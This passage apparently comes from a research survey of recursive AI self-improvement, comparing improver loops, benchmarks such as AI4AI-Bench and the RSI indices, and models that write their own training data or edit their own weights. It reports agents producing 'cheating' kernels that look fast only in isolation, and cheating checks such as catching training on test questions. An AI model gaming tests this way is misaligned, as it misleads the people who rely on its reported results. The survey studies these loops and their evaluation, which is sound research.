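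The outer-loop agent in the main run was Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. It stayed the same throughout, so the run had a frozen improver. The resulting research agent, however good, did none of the rewriting itself.

### Seven accepted rewrites

The main run lasted eight days. The loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

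Seven acceptances are weaker evidence than they seem. Under the idealized assumptions of Chen and colleagues, a loop whose 99 proposals were all useless would still accept 4.2 on average, and would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. Proposals that crashed received no grade, which lowers the average slightly. If a quarter of the 99 had crashed, it would be 3.9.

Srikanth and colleagues ran the procedure twice more, accepting two rewrites in one run and four in the other, which brought the total to 13 across three runs. Three loops of the same length as the first would accept a total of 12.6 on average even if no rewrite helped, so the count is almost no evidence that the rewrites did.

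The timing and size of the gains are somewhat better evidence that they were not just luck. A loop that produces no real improvement makes about half of its acceptances in the first ten proposals, when the record is still easy to beat. In the main run, five of the seven acceptances came at step 28 or later. Luck alone could raise the best grade by 0.075 only if the random error in each grade were about 0.03. On MLE-Bench, an outside benchmark of machine-learning contests also scored from 0 to 1, the standard errors were between 0.005 and 0.011. If the grades in the main run had similar errors, picking the highest grade would account for a rise of only 0.01 to 0.03.

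The strongest evidence comes from four outside benchmarks that had no influence on which rewrites the loop accepted. The researchers tested the starting agent, the agents from steps 47 and 85, and the production agent. Each figure comes with one standard error:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench | FML-Bench (research code) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
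| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 0.262 ± 0.205 |
| Step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 0.798 ± 0.003 |
| Step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 0.793 ± 0.005 |
| Production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 19.6 ± 1.0 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests by at least two and a half standard errors, which a run of lucky grades could not have produced. Weather forecasting was also unlike any of the loop's own tasks. The researchers used different models for two of the tests, GPT-5.4 on FML-Bench and Gemini 3.1 Pro on WeatherBench 2, so the gains did not depend on Gemini 3 Flash.

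The evidence that the final agent outperforms the production agent is more mixed. It clearly did so on ALE-Bench, but the differences on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench could be due to chance. Its lead on WeatherBench 2 is large but comes from only three runs of a single task, where the production agent found a comparable solution at most once.

Most of the progress came early. Between steps 47 and 85, the loop accepted two more rewrites, and only the ALE-Bench score clearly improved. The outside tests are therefore strong evidence of a better final agent, but weaker evidence that gains kept accumulating to the end.

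The rewrites fixed familiar engineering problems. The starting agent put the full history of its attempts into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made a typical prompt about 50 times smaller on two of the benchmarks and left more of the budget for the search. It also divided its effort among five styles of solution, whereas the starting agent had always refined its best one. Another added rule was meant to avoid choosing a solution that had scored well only by luck, but when the researchers replayed it on the outside tests, they found that it had never changed the agent's choice.

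A loop that selects for high scores could also have produced agents that cheat. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with kernels, small programs that speed up calculations on graphics processors. They counted a case as cheating if a kernel looked fast in isolation but lost more than half of its speedup, or crashed, inside a real training program. The cheating rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one. The production agent's rate was 39%.

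### The ignition test

These results don't show whether the new agents are better improvers. Srikanth and colleagues tested that separately, in what they call an ignition test. They put the step 47 agent in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the production agent, which had run the loop when it produced the step 47 agent. Both had to improve the same research agent, a copy of the step 47 agent, and each made three runs of 50 steps.

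The runs under the step 47 agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, and those under the production agent at 0.782. The runs under the step 47 agent got close to their final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 under the production agent, so the step 47 agent may have been faster. The researchers call the result inconclusive because there were only three runs on each side, but they say the step 47 agent was not obviously worse.

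The number of runs needed to settle it depends on how much the final grade varies between runs of the same improver. The researchers plot the range of the runs but do not report it as a number. The standard errors on MLE-Bench give a rough lower limit on this variation, because they reflect only the noise in measuring one finished agent, and separate runs also find different rewrites. A standard deviation of 0.01 is therefore a fairly optimistic guess, and 0.02 is plausible.

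With three runs per improver and a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between the two improvers is uncertain by about ±0.02. The main run gained only 0.075 in total, so one improver could have been better by a quarter of that gain without the test detecting it.

The usual formula for comparing two averages gives the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ at the 5% level, where σ is the standard deviation between runs:

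runs per improver ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

| True difference in final grade | Runs per improver if σ is 0.01 | Runs per improver if σ is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.005 | 63 | 250 |
| 0.002 | 390 | 1,570 |

The observed difference, 0.002, is too small to detect in practice and hardly worth finding. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take at least 32 runs in total, compared with the six that Weco made. At the pace of the main run, 50 steps take about four days, so 32 runs would take about 130 days of running time, though many could be done in parallel.

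More runs would not fix two other weaknesses. First, the endpoints are grades that the loop used for selection, so they include some luck, and the researchers did not test the resulting agents on the outside benchmarks. Second, there may have been little left to gain. The main run ended at 0.778, almost exactly where both sides of the ignition test ended. If about 0.78 is the highest grade these tasks and this model allow, a better improver would get there sooner but finish no higher. A test that starts from a cruder agent, or one that measures how quickly each improver reaches a set grade, would be more likely to distinguish the two.

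### Sivia, one edit from each improver

Comparing single edits takes far fewer resources than comparing whole runs. In *Sivia*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared single edits using a system that draws the overview diagrams that explain methods in machine-learning papers.

Sivia draws figures by following a set of written instructions, called its skill. People report mistakes in the figures, such as an arrow that leads to the wrong component. A language model then uses a second set of instructions, the updater, to turn these reports into changes to the skill. The updater is the improver here. After each round, the model revises it too, based on earlier edits and how well they worked. People decide which changes to keep, so the process is not fully automatic.

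After two rounds, Yuan and colleagues gave the original updater and the latest one the same skill and the same reports, and each produced a new version of the skill. The researchers then had Sivia draw two figures per paper with each version, for 48 papers not used in development. Raters who did not know which version had produced a figure checked ten relations it had to show. They found 81.56% of the relations correct with the original updater's skill and 91.46% with the latest updater's, a difference of 9.90 points (95% interval 6.46 to 13.44).

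That interval covers only variation between papers. The comparison involves one edited skill from each updater, and a language model would probably write a different edit if asked again. The interval is therefore evidence that one skill is better than the other, but weaker evidence of how the two updaters would compare over many edits. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their findings all come from one learning history and that they did not estimate the variation between runs.

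The latest updater also had an advantage because the comparison reused the mistake reports from the first round. The researchers had already revised this updater using those reports and the results of the edits that followed. The test papers were new, but a stricter test would also use mistake reports that were new to both updaters.

Yuan and colleagues also ran a frozen-improver comparison. Two rounds with a changing updater produced a score of 93.54%, compared with 84.17% when the original updater was used throughout. The frozen-improver and shared-start designs can give different results, but here they gave nearly the same advantage, 9.38 points over the whole run and 9.90 from the shared start.

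### Crude improvers and polished ones

The later improver did better than the earlier one in MetaRSI, Sivia, STOP with GPT-4, and the *Hyperagents* experiment that kept the original task agent and swapped only the improver. Chen and colleagues record one more positive result at equal budgets, from MASS, the system whose gains with model judges did not carry over to tests that ran its code.

In STOP and *Hyperagents*, the researchers deliberately made the first improver simple. Zelikman and colleagues did not believe that the improvers STOP produced were better than those experts build by hand. In AIDE², by contrast, the new agent was tested against a product that people had spent two years developing, and the test found no clear difference. These results would make sense if loops quickly reach the methods engineers already know and further progress is then harder, or if the AIDE² test was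 too small to show a difference.

Nobody has put the AIDE² starting agent in charge of the outer loop, and doing so would help to decide whether the loop made its agent a better improver. If the starting agent did much worse than the production agent, a tie between the production agent and the step 47 agent would mean that the loop had greatly improved its agent as an improver. If it did just as well, either the rewrites made no difference to this skill or the test cannot detect the difference.

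The results conflict more directly on how capable the underlying model must be. STOP failed with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which suggested that a loop needs one of the strongest models of its day. MetaRSI worked with a model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time. Part of the explanation is that models improved between 2023 and 2026, but the loops also have different rules. MetaRSI limits each change to a few named parts of the system and releases a new version only if it scores strictly higher than the best so far, whereas STOP hands control to each new improver. A weak model can therefore do much less damage in MetaRSI. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run STOP with a newer model, or rerun it with GPT-3.5 after adding a score check like MetaRSI's.

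MetaRSI comes closest to testing whether self-improvement compounds, because it revised its improver over several terms. The researchers could test this further without running longer loops by giving the improvers from the second, third, fourth and fifth terms identical copies of the first released system and checking whether each improves its copy more than the previous one did.

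## Benchmarks of AI systems improving AI systems

Same-start comparisons take many runs, and researchers have mostly used them to compare two versions of one improver. Benchmarks can cover many more improvers by giving each one the same AI system to improve. Unlike ordinary benchmarks, they score the improver by how well that system works afterwards. An early attempt, *Auto-Enhance* (2024), asked one agent to raise another agent's performance on existing benchmarks.

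More recent benchmarks differ in what the agent may change. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) has agents rewrite the algorithms that train other models, and *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) has them design the training data. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents edit their own prompts, memory and harness. OpenAI and Vals AI each combine scores on several research tasks into a single number, which both call an RSI index, for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's index appears in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the launch announcement for that family of models, and Vals AI's is the *Vals RSI Index* (2026).

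| Benchmark | What the agent changes | What marks the result | Does the agent change itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4AI-Bench | Code that trains or alters small models | An evaluator hidden from the agent | No |
| RSIBench-Data | Training data for another model | A fixed service, on the tasks that also guided the search | Only in one side experiment |
| SelfImprove-Bench | Prompts, memory and harness | The scoring rules of games | Yes, but its model stays fixed |
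| OpenAI's RSI Index | Research code, kernels and small models | OpenAI's own tests | No |
| Vals RSI Index | A compression program, a small model, a harness and a larger model | Vals AI's tests, mostly on hidden data | No |

In most of these benchmarks, the agent stops making changes before the final test, which Zhou and colleagues call offline evaluation. Other benchmarks isolate one component of self-improvement. PAST-Bench, for example, compares agents with and without their stored experience.

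### Rewriting the training algorithm

AI4AI-Bench has ten tasks, each built around research code that trains or alters a model in a different way. One uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful behavior. Another uses pruning, which removes weights from a finished model. The agent has four hours on one graphics processor to improve the code. It can check its ideas any number of times with an approximate test that takes little compute, but it cannot run the final test.

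When the time is up, the agent submits only its code. Chi and colleagues run this code from scratch for up to twelve hours, and a fixed evaluator scores the resulting model. They run the original code under the same limit for comparison. The agent therefore cannot submit a model it trained in some other way, or use the final test to choose between its ideas. On some tasks, the low-compute test and the final test draw on the same collection of examples, so the final questions are not always new to the agent.

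The ten tasks use different units, so Chi and colleagues convert every result to a common scale. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. For a result *x* that is better than the original's result *b*, the score is

0.1 + 0.9 × (*x* − *b*) / (*p* − *b*)

where *p* is the perfect result. The pruning task measures perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text, and the formula uses its logarithm. The original code produces a perplexity of 53.4, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 3.98 and 0. An agent that reached 16.2, whose logarithm is 2.79, covered 30% of the distance and scored 0.37.

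Chi and colleagues tested six models, most of them at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.191. In 124 attempts, the agent scored lower than the original code.

An average of 0.250 means that Opus 5 covered about a sixth of the distance from the original algorithm to a perfect result. A perfect result is often out of reach, so the score is better than it sounds. On one task, it would require a model with only 1.5 billion parameters to solve every problem in a hard mathematics competition, and with the original code the model solves 43.6%. The benchmark has no human attempts, so it does not show how the agents compare with researchers who have the same four hours.

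One task also has an outsized effect on the averages. Without it, the overall average falls from 0.166 to 0.147, and Opus 5's from 0.250 to 0.205. The task's original code uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve board puzzles. The most successful agents instead generated many puzzles, labeled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. Several of the resulting models solved every test puzzle. The improvement was real, but the method works only where a program can already find the right answer, so it would be of limited use for training the next general-purpose model.

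In the pruning task, part of one agent's gain came from using more computation. The original code removes weights in one pass. The agent added two rounds of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and reduced the perplexity to about 13. A human researcher might well have done the same, but the new procedure used much more computation than the original.

### What the agents changed, and the effect of effort

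Adding training steps and inventing a better learning method can both raise a score, so Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the edits into two groups. Some edits change only the settings of a training run, such as its length or the size of each weight update. Others change how the model learns, for example by changing the quantity that training minimizes or the examples used.

Of the 263 submissions whose change the model could classify, 141 kept the learning method the same. These scored 0.126 on average, compared with 0.226 for the 122 that changed it. Without the puzzle task, the averages are 0.128 and 0.182. Stronger agents changed the learning method more often, so the gap does not prove that a weaker agent would have scored higher by changing it.

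The share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that more effort helps because it leads agents to attempt the changes that improve scores, rather than because it makes those attempts better.

Their figures suggest that this explains about half of the rise. If changing how the model learns adds 0.100, raising the share of such submissions by 56 percentage points should raise the average by 0.056, but it rose by 0.102. Agents that thought longer also tested more ideas and failed outright less often. Of the 19 attempts that produced no usable model, 12 were at the two lowest settings.

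The puzzle task also accounts for more than half of the rise between the lowest and highest effort settings for the three GPT-5.6 models, the only ones run at the lowest setting. No model improved with every increase in effort. Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort, where it solved the puzzles perfectly, and did worse at the two highest settings, where it made mistakes on them.

### Choosing what a model learns from

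RSIBench-Data keeps the training algorithm fixed and lets the agent choose the data. The agent writes or collects training examples for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, an open model trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. A shared service trains the model on these examples, tests it, and returns the score with records of what went wrong. The agent can revise its data and try again for up to 16 hours before submitting one version. Each attempt starts from the same base model.

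Meng and colleagues tested four agents on six benchmarks and report one run for each of the 24 combinations:

| Benchmark | Base model | Worst of four agents | Best of four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.0% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 7.0% | 5.0% | 22.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 1.1% | 5.6% | 20.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | 61.0% | 52.0% | 65.0% |
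| AIME 2026 | 30.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% |

The agents usually improved the model, but in four of the 24 runs they made it worse. GPT-5.6 Sol led on four benchmarks but came last on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent could use Claude Opus 4.8 to write worked solutions for the training data, so some of the gains may reflect a weaker model learning to copy a stronger one more than the agent's skill at research.

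Meng and colleagues stress that the agents did not learn consistently from feedback. In 23 runs, the agent made further attempts after reaching its best score. The last attempt scored below the best in 18 of these runs (78%) and matched it in the other five.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run that continues past its best score can only end with a tie or a lower score. Agents also have a reason to keep going after a success and stop after a failure. Most searches that involve some luck would show the same pattern, which does little harm if the agent submits its best version.

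A more informative measure is the number of runs in which a later attempt beat the first, which was 14 of 24. If feedback were useless and each of the *n* attempts in a run were equally likely to score highest, a later attempt would beat the first with probability 1 − 1/*n*. The runs had 2 to 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5, so luck alone would produce a better later attempt in about 16 to 20 of the 24 runs, or somewhat fewer if scores often tied. The result therefore gives no sign that the agents learned from feedback.

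In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% on AIME 2026 for eight attempts and then jumped to 55%, which is too large a change to be luck.

Meng and colleagues produced the final scores by rerunning each chosen version on the same tasks the agent had used to choose it. Even so, Sonnet 5's version fell from 64% to 52% on GPQA Diamond. Across the 12 runs on GPQA Diamond, AIME and Terminal-Bench, the score at selection and the final score differed by an average of 3.9 points, as much as the best agent's gain on GPQA Diamond.

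### Five levels of transfer

In SelfImprove-Bench, an agent plays one of six games, receives feedback after each task, and revises its own prompts, memory or harness before continuing. The underlying model stays the same. Xu and colleagues compared three methods: ACE, which keeps a growing playbook of advice; AHE, which edits its prompts, tools and harness; and the hyperagents of Zhang and colleagues.

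The benchmark's main purpose is to find out how far the gains carry over. Xu and colleagues sort the games by whether they mainly require planning, reasoning or exploration, and they test each agent at up to five levels:

| Level | Test | Results that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | The same tasks again | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New tasks of the same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder tasks in the same game | 14 of 18 |
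| G3 | Another game that requires the same ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | Another game that requires a different ability | 5 of 8 |

Each result is for one method developed on one game, and the figures for G4 cover only hyperagents. At G0, Xu and colleagues compare two versions from partway through a run, whereas at the other levels they compare the first version with the last. The low count at G0 therefore does not mean that agents did worse on familiar tasks than on new ones.

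The methods often improved on new tasks of the same kind, but were about as likely as not to improve on a different game. All three did better at Sweepmine after developing on Hero but worse at Hero after developing on Sweepmine, although both games mainly require reasoning.

To compare agents that start from different scores, Xu and colleagues calculate the share of the available headroom that each one closed:

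HCI = (new score − old score) / (reference score − old score)

The Headroom-Closed Index (HCI) is the share of the gap between a system's starting score and a reference score that the system closes. In a game called MC, where the reference score is 1, AHE rose from 0.505 to 0.720 on new tasks. It gained 0.215 of a possible 0.495, so its HCI was 43%.

The formula becomes unstable when an agent starts close to the reference. In the game Farm, AHE's score fell only slightly, from 1.105 to 1.080, but its HCI was −33.8% because the reference was just 0.074 above its starting score. HCI also depends on which reference is chosen. Hyperagents have an HCI of 100% on new tasks in Farm and Combat, but this shows only that they did best of the three methods, because the figures for the other two fit only if the reference was the hyperagents' own final score.

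In the study's main experiments, none of the changes that survived to the end of a run affected the improver, although hyperagents were free to edit theirs. When Xu and colleagues ran a version that explicitly allowed changes to the improver, 20% to 45% of the surviving changes affected it.

In a small frozen-improver comparison on Combat, a harness that started at 0.751 reached 1.207 with a fixed improver and 1.326 with one that could change. The fixed improver achieved about four-fifths of the changing improver's gain. Two other runs with changing improvers but different models reached 1.274 and 0.941, so the choice of model made a bigger difference than freezing the improver did.

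### OpenAI's RSI Index

OpenAI released its index in July 2026 with the three GPT-5.6 models, called Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most capable and Luna the cheapest. The launch announcement gives the index along with scores on four tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Writing kernels | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% |
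| Speeding up training (NanoGPT) | 9.69% | 14.5% | 1.66% | 2.65% |
| Training a base model (PostTrainBench Lite) | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% |
| RSI Index | 57.9% | 56.3% | 41.9% | 41.7% |

According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, the debugging test uses 41 real faults that arose in the company's experiments and took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. The kernel test requires writing fast, correct kernels for OpenAI's own hardware.

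In the NanoGPT test, the model has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model to a set quality, and the score is the share of training time saved. Sol saved about 10%, while the best human solution saves 72%. In PostTrainBench Lite, the model has five hours to train a small base model for a particular benchmark. The score is how much of the gap it closes between the base model and a version already trained to follow instructions. A second language model checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and cheating results in a score of zero.

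OpenAI has not disclosed how it combines the results. The index is not a plain average of the four scores, which would give Sol 47.3% and put Luna 4 points behind GPT-5.5. The index puts Luna 0.2 points ahead, even though Luna did better on only one of the four tests. No weighted average of the four scores gives all four index values, so OpenAI must either rescale the scores or include something else. The system card describes a fifth test, made up of machine-learning competitions, which the index may include.

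Without the formula, nobody outside OpenAI can work out which skills produced the 16.2-point rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol. Other companies cannot calculate the index for their own models, and readers cannot check whether a later index measures the same mix of skills. The ranking of Sol and Terra also depends on the formula. Sol is 1.6 points ahead on the index, but Terra did better on two of the four tests, both of which involve training a model.

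The index is also hard to follow over time. OpenAI ran the same tests on its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, and reports that the debugging score rose to 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 faults. That is still below the level the company treats as a sign of "High" capability at self-improvement. Astra also beat Sol at speeding up training. But the results tables in the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, do not include the RSI Index.

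OpenAI also described a case from its own work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, a researcher gave Sol a short prompt, and Sol found the settings, chose the processors and launched the later stage of Luna's training. An OpenAI employee explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own training. Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model, a job that might have taken two researchers an extra two weeks. The task was easier in one respect than PostTrainBench Lite, where the model has to come up with the training recipe itself.

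### An index with published weights

The Vals RSI Index is easier to check, because Vals AI publishes the score for each of its four tasks and weights them equally. The agents have between 12 and 30 hours per task:

- compress 100 megabytes of Wikipedia as far as possible
- improve a program that trains a small language model
- improve the harness of a model that grades web applications
- train an existing 35-billion-parameter model to answer financial questions

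On each task, 0 is the starting point, 0.5 is a reference result and 1 is the theoretical best. The references vary, and include published research, agreement between human graders and the score of another AI model. These are the results for six of the 27 models:

| Model | Compression | Training a small model | Grading harness | Financial questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
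| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.24 |

Readers who think one task matters less than the others can recalculate the average. Leaving out the grading harness task, for example, would put Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2.

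The newest models did best at compression and at training a small model, where Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both beat the reference, a published human result. Their training runs also used far less compute than the original research, although the conditions were not identical.

Improving an existing model was much harder. Only seven of the 27 models raised the score on financial questions above the original 35.4%. Two left it unchanged, and 18 lowered it. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the newer models, lowered it to 29.1%. Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, found that neither gave better answers, and submitted the original weights with a prompt containing extra instructions about finance. The prompt raised the score to 40.0%, one of the best results in the training task.

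Newer models were not reliably better at harness work either. GPT-5.6 Sol's harness agreed with human graders 77.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for GPT-6 Astra's. Astra had picked a design that looked better during development but generalized poorly to new applications. Each model had only one run per task, so another attempt might reverse some of these rankings. Grading noise also misled some agents. After identical harnesses got different scores, Qwen 3.8 Max began testing unchanged copies alongside its new versions to measure how much scores varied by chance.

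All of these tasks require an agent to choose good experiments and write the code to run them, and a single score mixes the two skills. Running more experiments does not guarantee a better result. In the small-model task, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most other models, while Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and came fourth. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed *TasteVal* to test the choice of experiments separately from coding.

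### From one improvement to the next

Every model in these benchmarks starts from the same system, so comparing an older model with a newer one is a kind of same-start comparison. Given five hours and the same base models, GPT-5.5 closed 38.8% of the gap in PostTrainBench Lite, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 50.3%. Unlike a higher score on ordinary coding tasks, this result is direct evidence that the newer model is better at this sort of improvement work.

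But GPT-5.5 did not turn itself into Sol, so the comparison is not evidence that a self-improvement loop produced the better improver. The comparison also measures each model's ability to improve other models rather than itself. The base models in PostTrainBench Lite have at most 4 billion parameters, and a model that can improve them may be unable to improve a system as capable as itself.

The improved systems in these benchmarks also do not go on to improve anything. A benchmark could test whether they can by giving the original agent and the system it improved the same starting point and comparing the improvements each makes. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey, reports that most robotics benchmarks test a system at a single point in time. It argues that to support a claim about improvement over several rounds, researchers must also fix in advance what carries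 over between rounds and what stays hidden for the final test.

In a few experiments, including some runs in *RSI-Env*, the agent tries to improve its own system. In a side experiment by Meng and colleagues, the model Kimi K2.6 designed training data for another copy of itself. Before training, the model solved 33% of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The agent made seven attempts, at a cost of about $739. It stopped the first one early, and the other six scored 8%, 10%, 21%, 16%, 22% and 21%.

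The agent got better at preparing data. The 8% came from a program that dropped the results of tool calls from the training examples, a fault the agent found and fixed. But it never produced a version as good as the model it started with. Meng and colleagues suggest that Kimi K2.6 was already good at such tasks, which makes helpful training data harder to find than for a base model.

The test itself may also partly explain the low scores. The version that scored 22% had trained for a single step on one tiny example, which should have left the model almost unchanged, yet it scored 11 points lower than the original. Chance could explain a gap of that size on 100 tasks, and so could a difference in how the test system ran modified models. If the test system caused the gap, the later attempts may have done less damage than their scores suggest. Rerunning the original model and the barely trained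 one several times each would help to settle this and take far fewer resources than another search for better data.

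## Loops that run without people or outside scores

When Meng and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6 to improve a copy of itself, they supplied the goal, the training service and the test. In a closed loop, the system would have to supply all three itself. Foundation models can already diagnose failures, propose changes and write the code or data for them, and they often decide what to keep. People still choose most of the goals and tests, repair the surrounding software and pay for the computing.

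The need for a person to judge the results is an old problem. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite its own rules of thumb, but Ren and colleagues recount that it relied on its user to interpret its output and remove unproductive rules. A customer-service system described in *CARE* (2026) deliberately keeps people involved. An outside model diagnoses the failures of the company's own model, because the designers reasoned that a model that diagnosed itself would reinforce its own errors. Engineers repair faults outside the company's model, and a person approves each new version. Even AIDE², which ran unattended for eight days, used tasks, grading and a budget that people had fixed beforehand.

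### Models that write their own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a system that rewards a model for writing useful training material for itself. For each passage it reads, the model writes a "self-edit" containing training examples and sometimes settings such as the learning rate. A standard training procedure then uses the self-edit to update the model's weights. The model therefore practices modifying itself as well as performing the task.

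The main test used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The updated model had to answer without seeing the passage, so it could use only what was in its weights. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and training data the model wrote itself worked better than data written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

People supplied SEAL's passages, questions and training procedure. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any code that changes the system, whereas SEAL's contain only data and settings for a fixed update rule. The new facts came from the passages, so SEAL shows that a model can learn to absorb outside information better, but not that it can improve without any.

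### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training procedure. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, access to its own weights and asked it to fix whatever made it fail at mathematics problems.

Each session starts with a report on the model's graded answers to practice problems. The model can then run Python code up to 200 times to read or replace its weights. It can also run itself up to 20 times to test an edit or read its hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token. The software blocks ordinary training tools. In the main set of sessions, the software also tests the final edit on 256 problems hidden from the model, and the model then submits or withdraws the edit.

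In an earlier session, 80.5% of the practice answers had run into a limit of 4,096 tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but that it often failed to stop. These are the results of the eight main sessions, in percentage points:

| Session | Outcome | Gain on the 256 hidden problems | Gain on 490 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Submitted | 2.5 | 0.5 |
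| 2 | Submitted | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | Kept no edit | | |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrew the edit | 0.2 each | |
| 8 | Submitted | 2.5 | 6.6 |

The edit from session 8 raised accuracy on the held-out problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain of 6.6 points (95% interval 5.0 to 8.1). The improvement is well established because the model answered each problem eight times and the researchers had fixed the test in advance.

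Fan and colleagues also report that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the gains did not build on one another. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. Accuracy kept rising because the three submitted edits happened to come in ascending order, a one in six chance if the order were random. If session 8 had come first, the next submitted edit would have made the model worse. The check on hidden problems would not have revealed this, because the edit from session 2 scored better on it than the one from session 8. Having the edited model run the next session remains future work.

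The best edit added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, a drop about as large as the gain in accuracy. Most of the gain therefore probably came from the model finishing solutions it could already work out.

Smaller models from the same family did badly. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion model withdrew its edits after scoring zero in its own tests, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but these smaller models had only one session each, with answers of up to 16,384 tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit in its one session at that limit. It succeeded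 only with the shorter limit, which left time for more tests.

A second task gives a fairer comparison. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise in a copy of each model, then told the undamaged model only that some of the copy's values were corrupted. The largest model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but it also altered 19 healthy matrices. Together, these changes raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The change to the damaged matrix alone would have raised it to 55.0%. None of the smaller models restored any accuracy.

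### Improvement with only a general aim

All of these models had practice problems with known answers. The environment in *RSI-Env* can hide both the benchmark and its scores from the agent. Under the most open instruction, the agent must improve its general capabilities, avoid getting worse at anything, and find its own evidence of progress. In other runs, the instruction names a broad area, such as reasoning or knowledge.

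The starting system was the open model Qwen3.8-27B with a minimal harness. It had ten rounds of up to three hours each, and every new version took over the work of improving the system. A separate controller checked only that a new version would run, and did not ask whether it was better. The researchers tested the final versions on four benchmarks that the agent never saw:

| Aim | GPQA Diamond (science) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | SimpleQA (facts) |
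|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 65.2% | 53.3% | 12.4% | 82.0% |
| General improvement | 73.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 77.2% |
| Better reasoning | 69.2% | 53.3% | 6.7% | 80.0% |
| Better work with tools | 70.2% | 70.0% | 14.6% | 80.0% |
| Better use of knowledge | 53.0% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 88.0% |

With the general aim, the agent gained 8.0 points on science questions and lost 4.8 on factual ones. Random variation in its answers would give these differences standard errors of roughly 2.7 and 1.5 points, so both are probably real. The gain on AIME is only three more correct answers out of 90. The agent also installed just one new version in 29 hours, so one improvement had little opportunity to build on another.

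The knowledge run came closer to a loop. The first new harness raised the SimpleQA score from 82.0% to 85.0%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained a new model, which reached 88.0%. But the final system scored 12.2 points lower than the original on GPQA Diamond, and the agent had no outside score that would have shown the drop.

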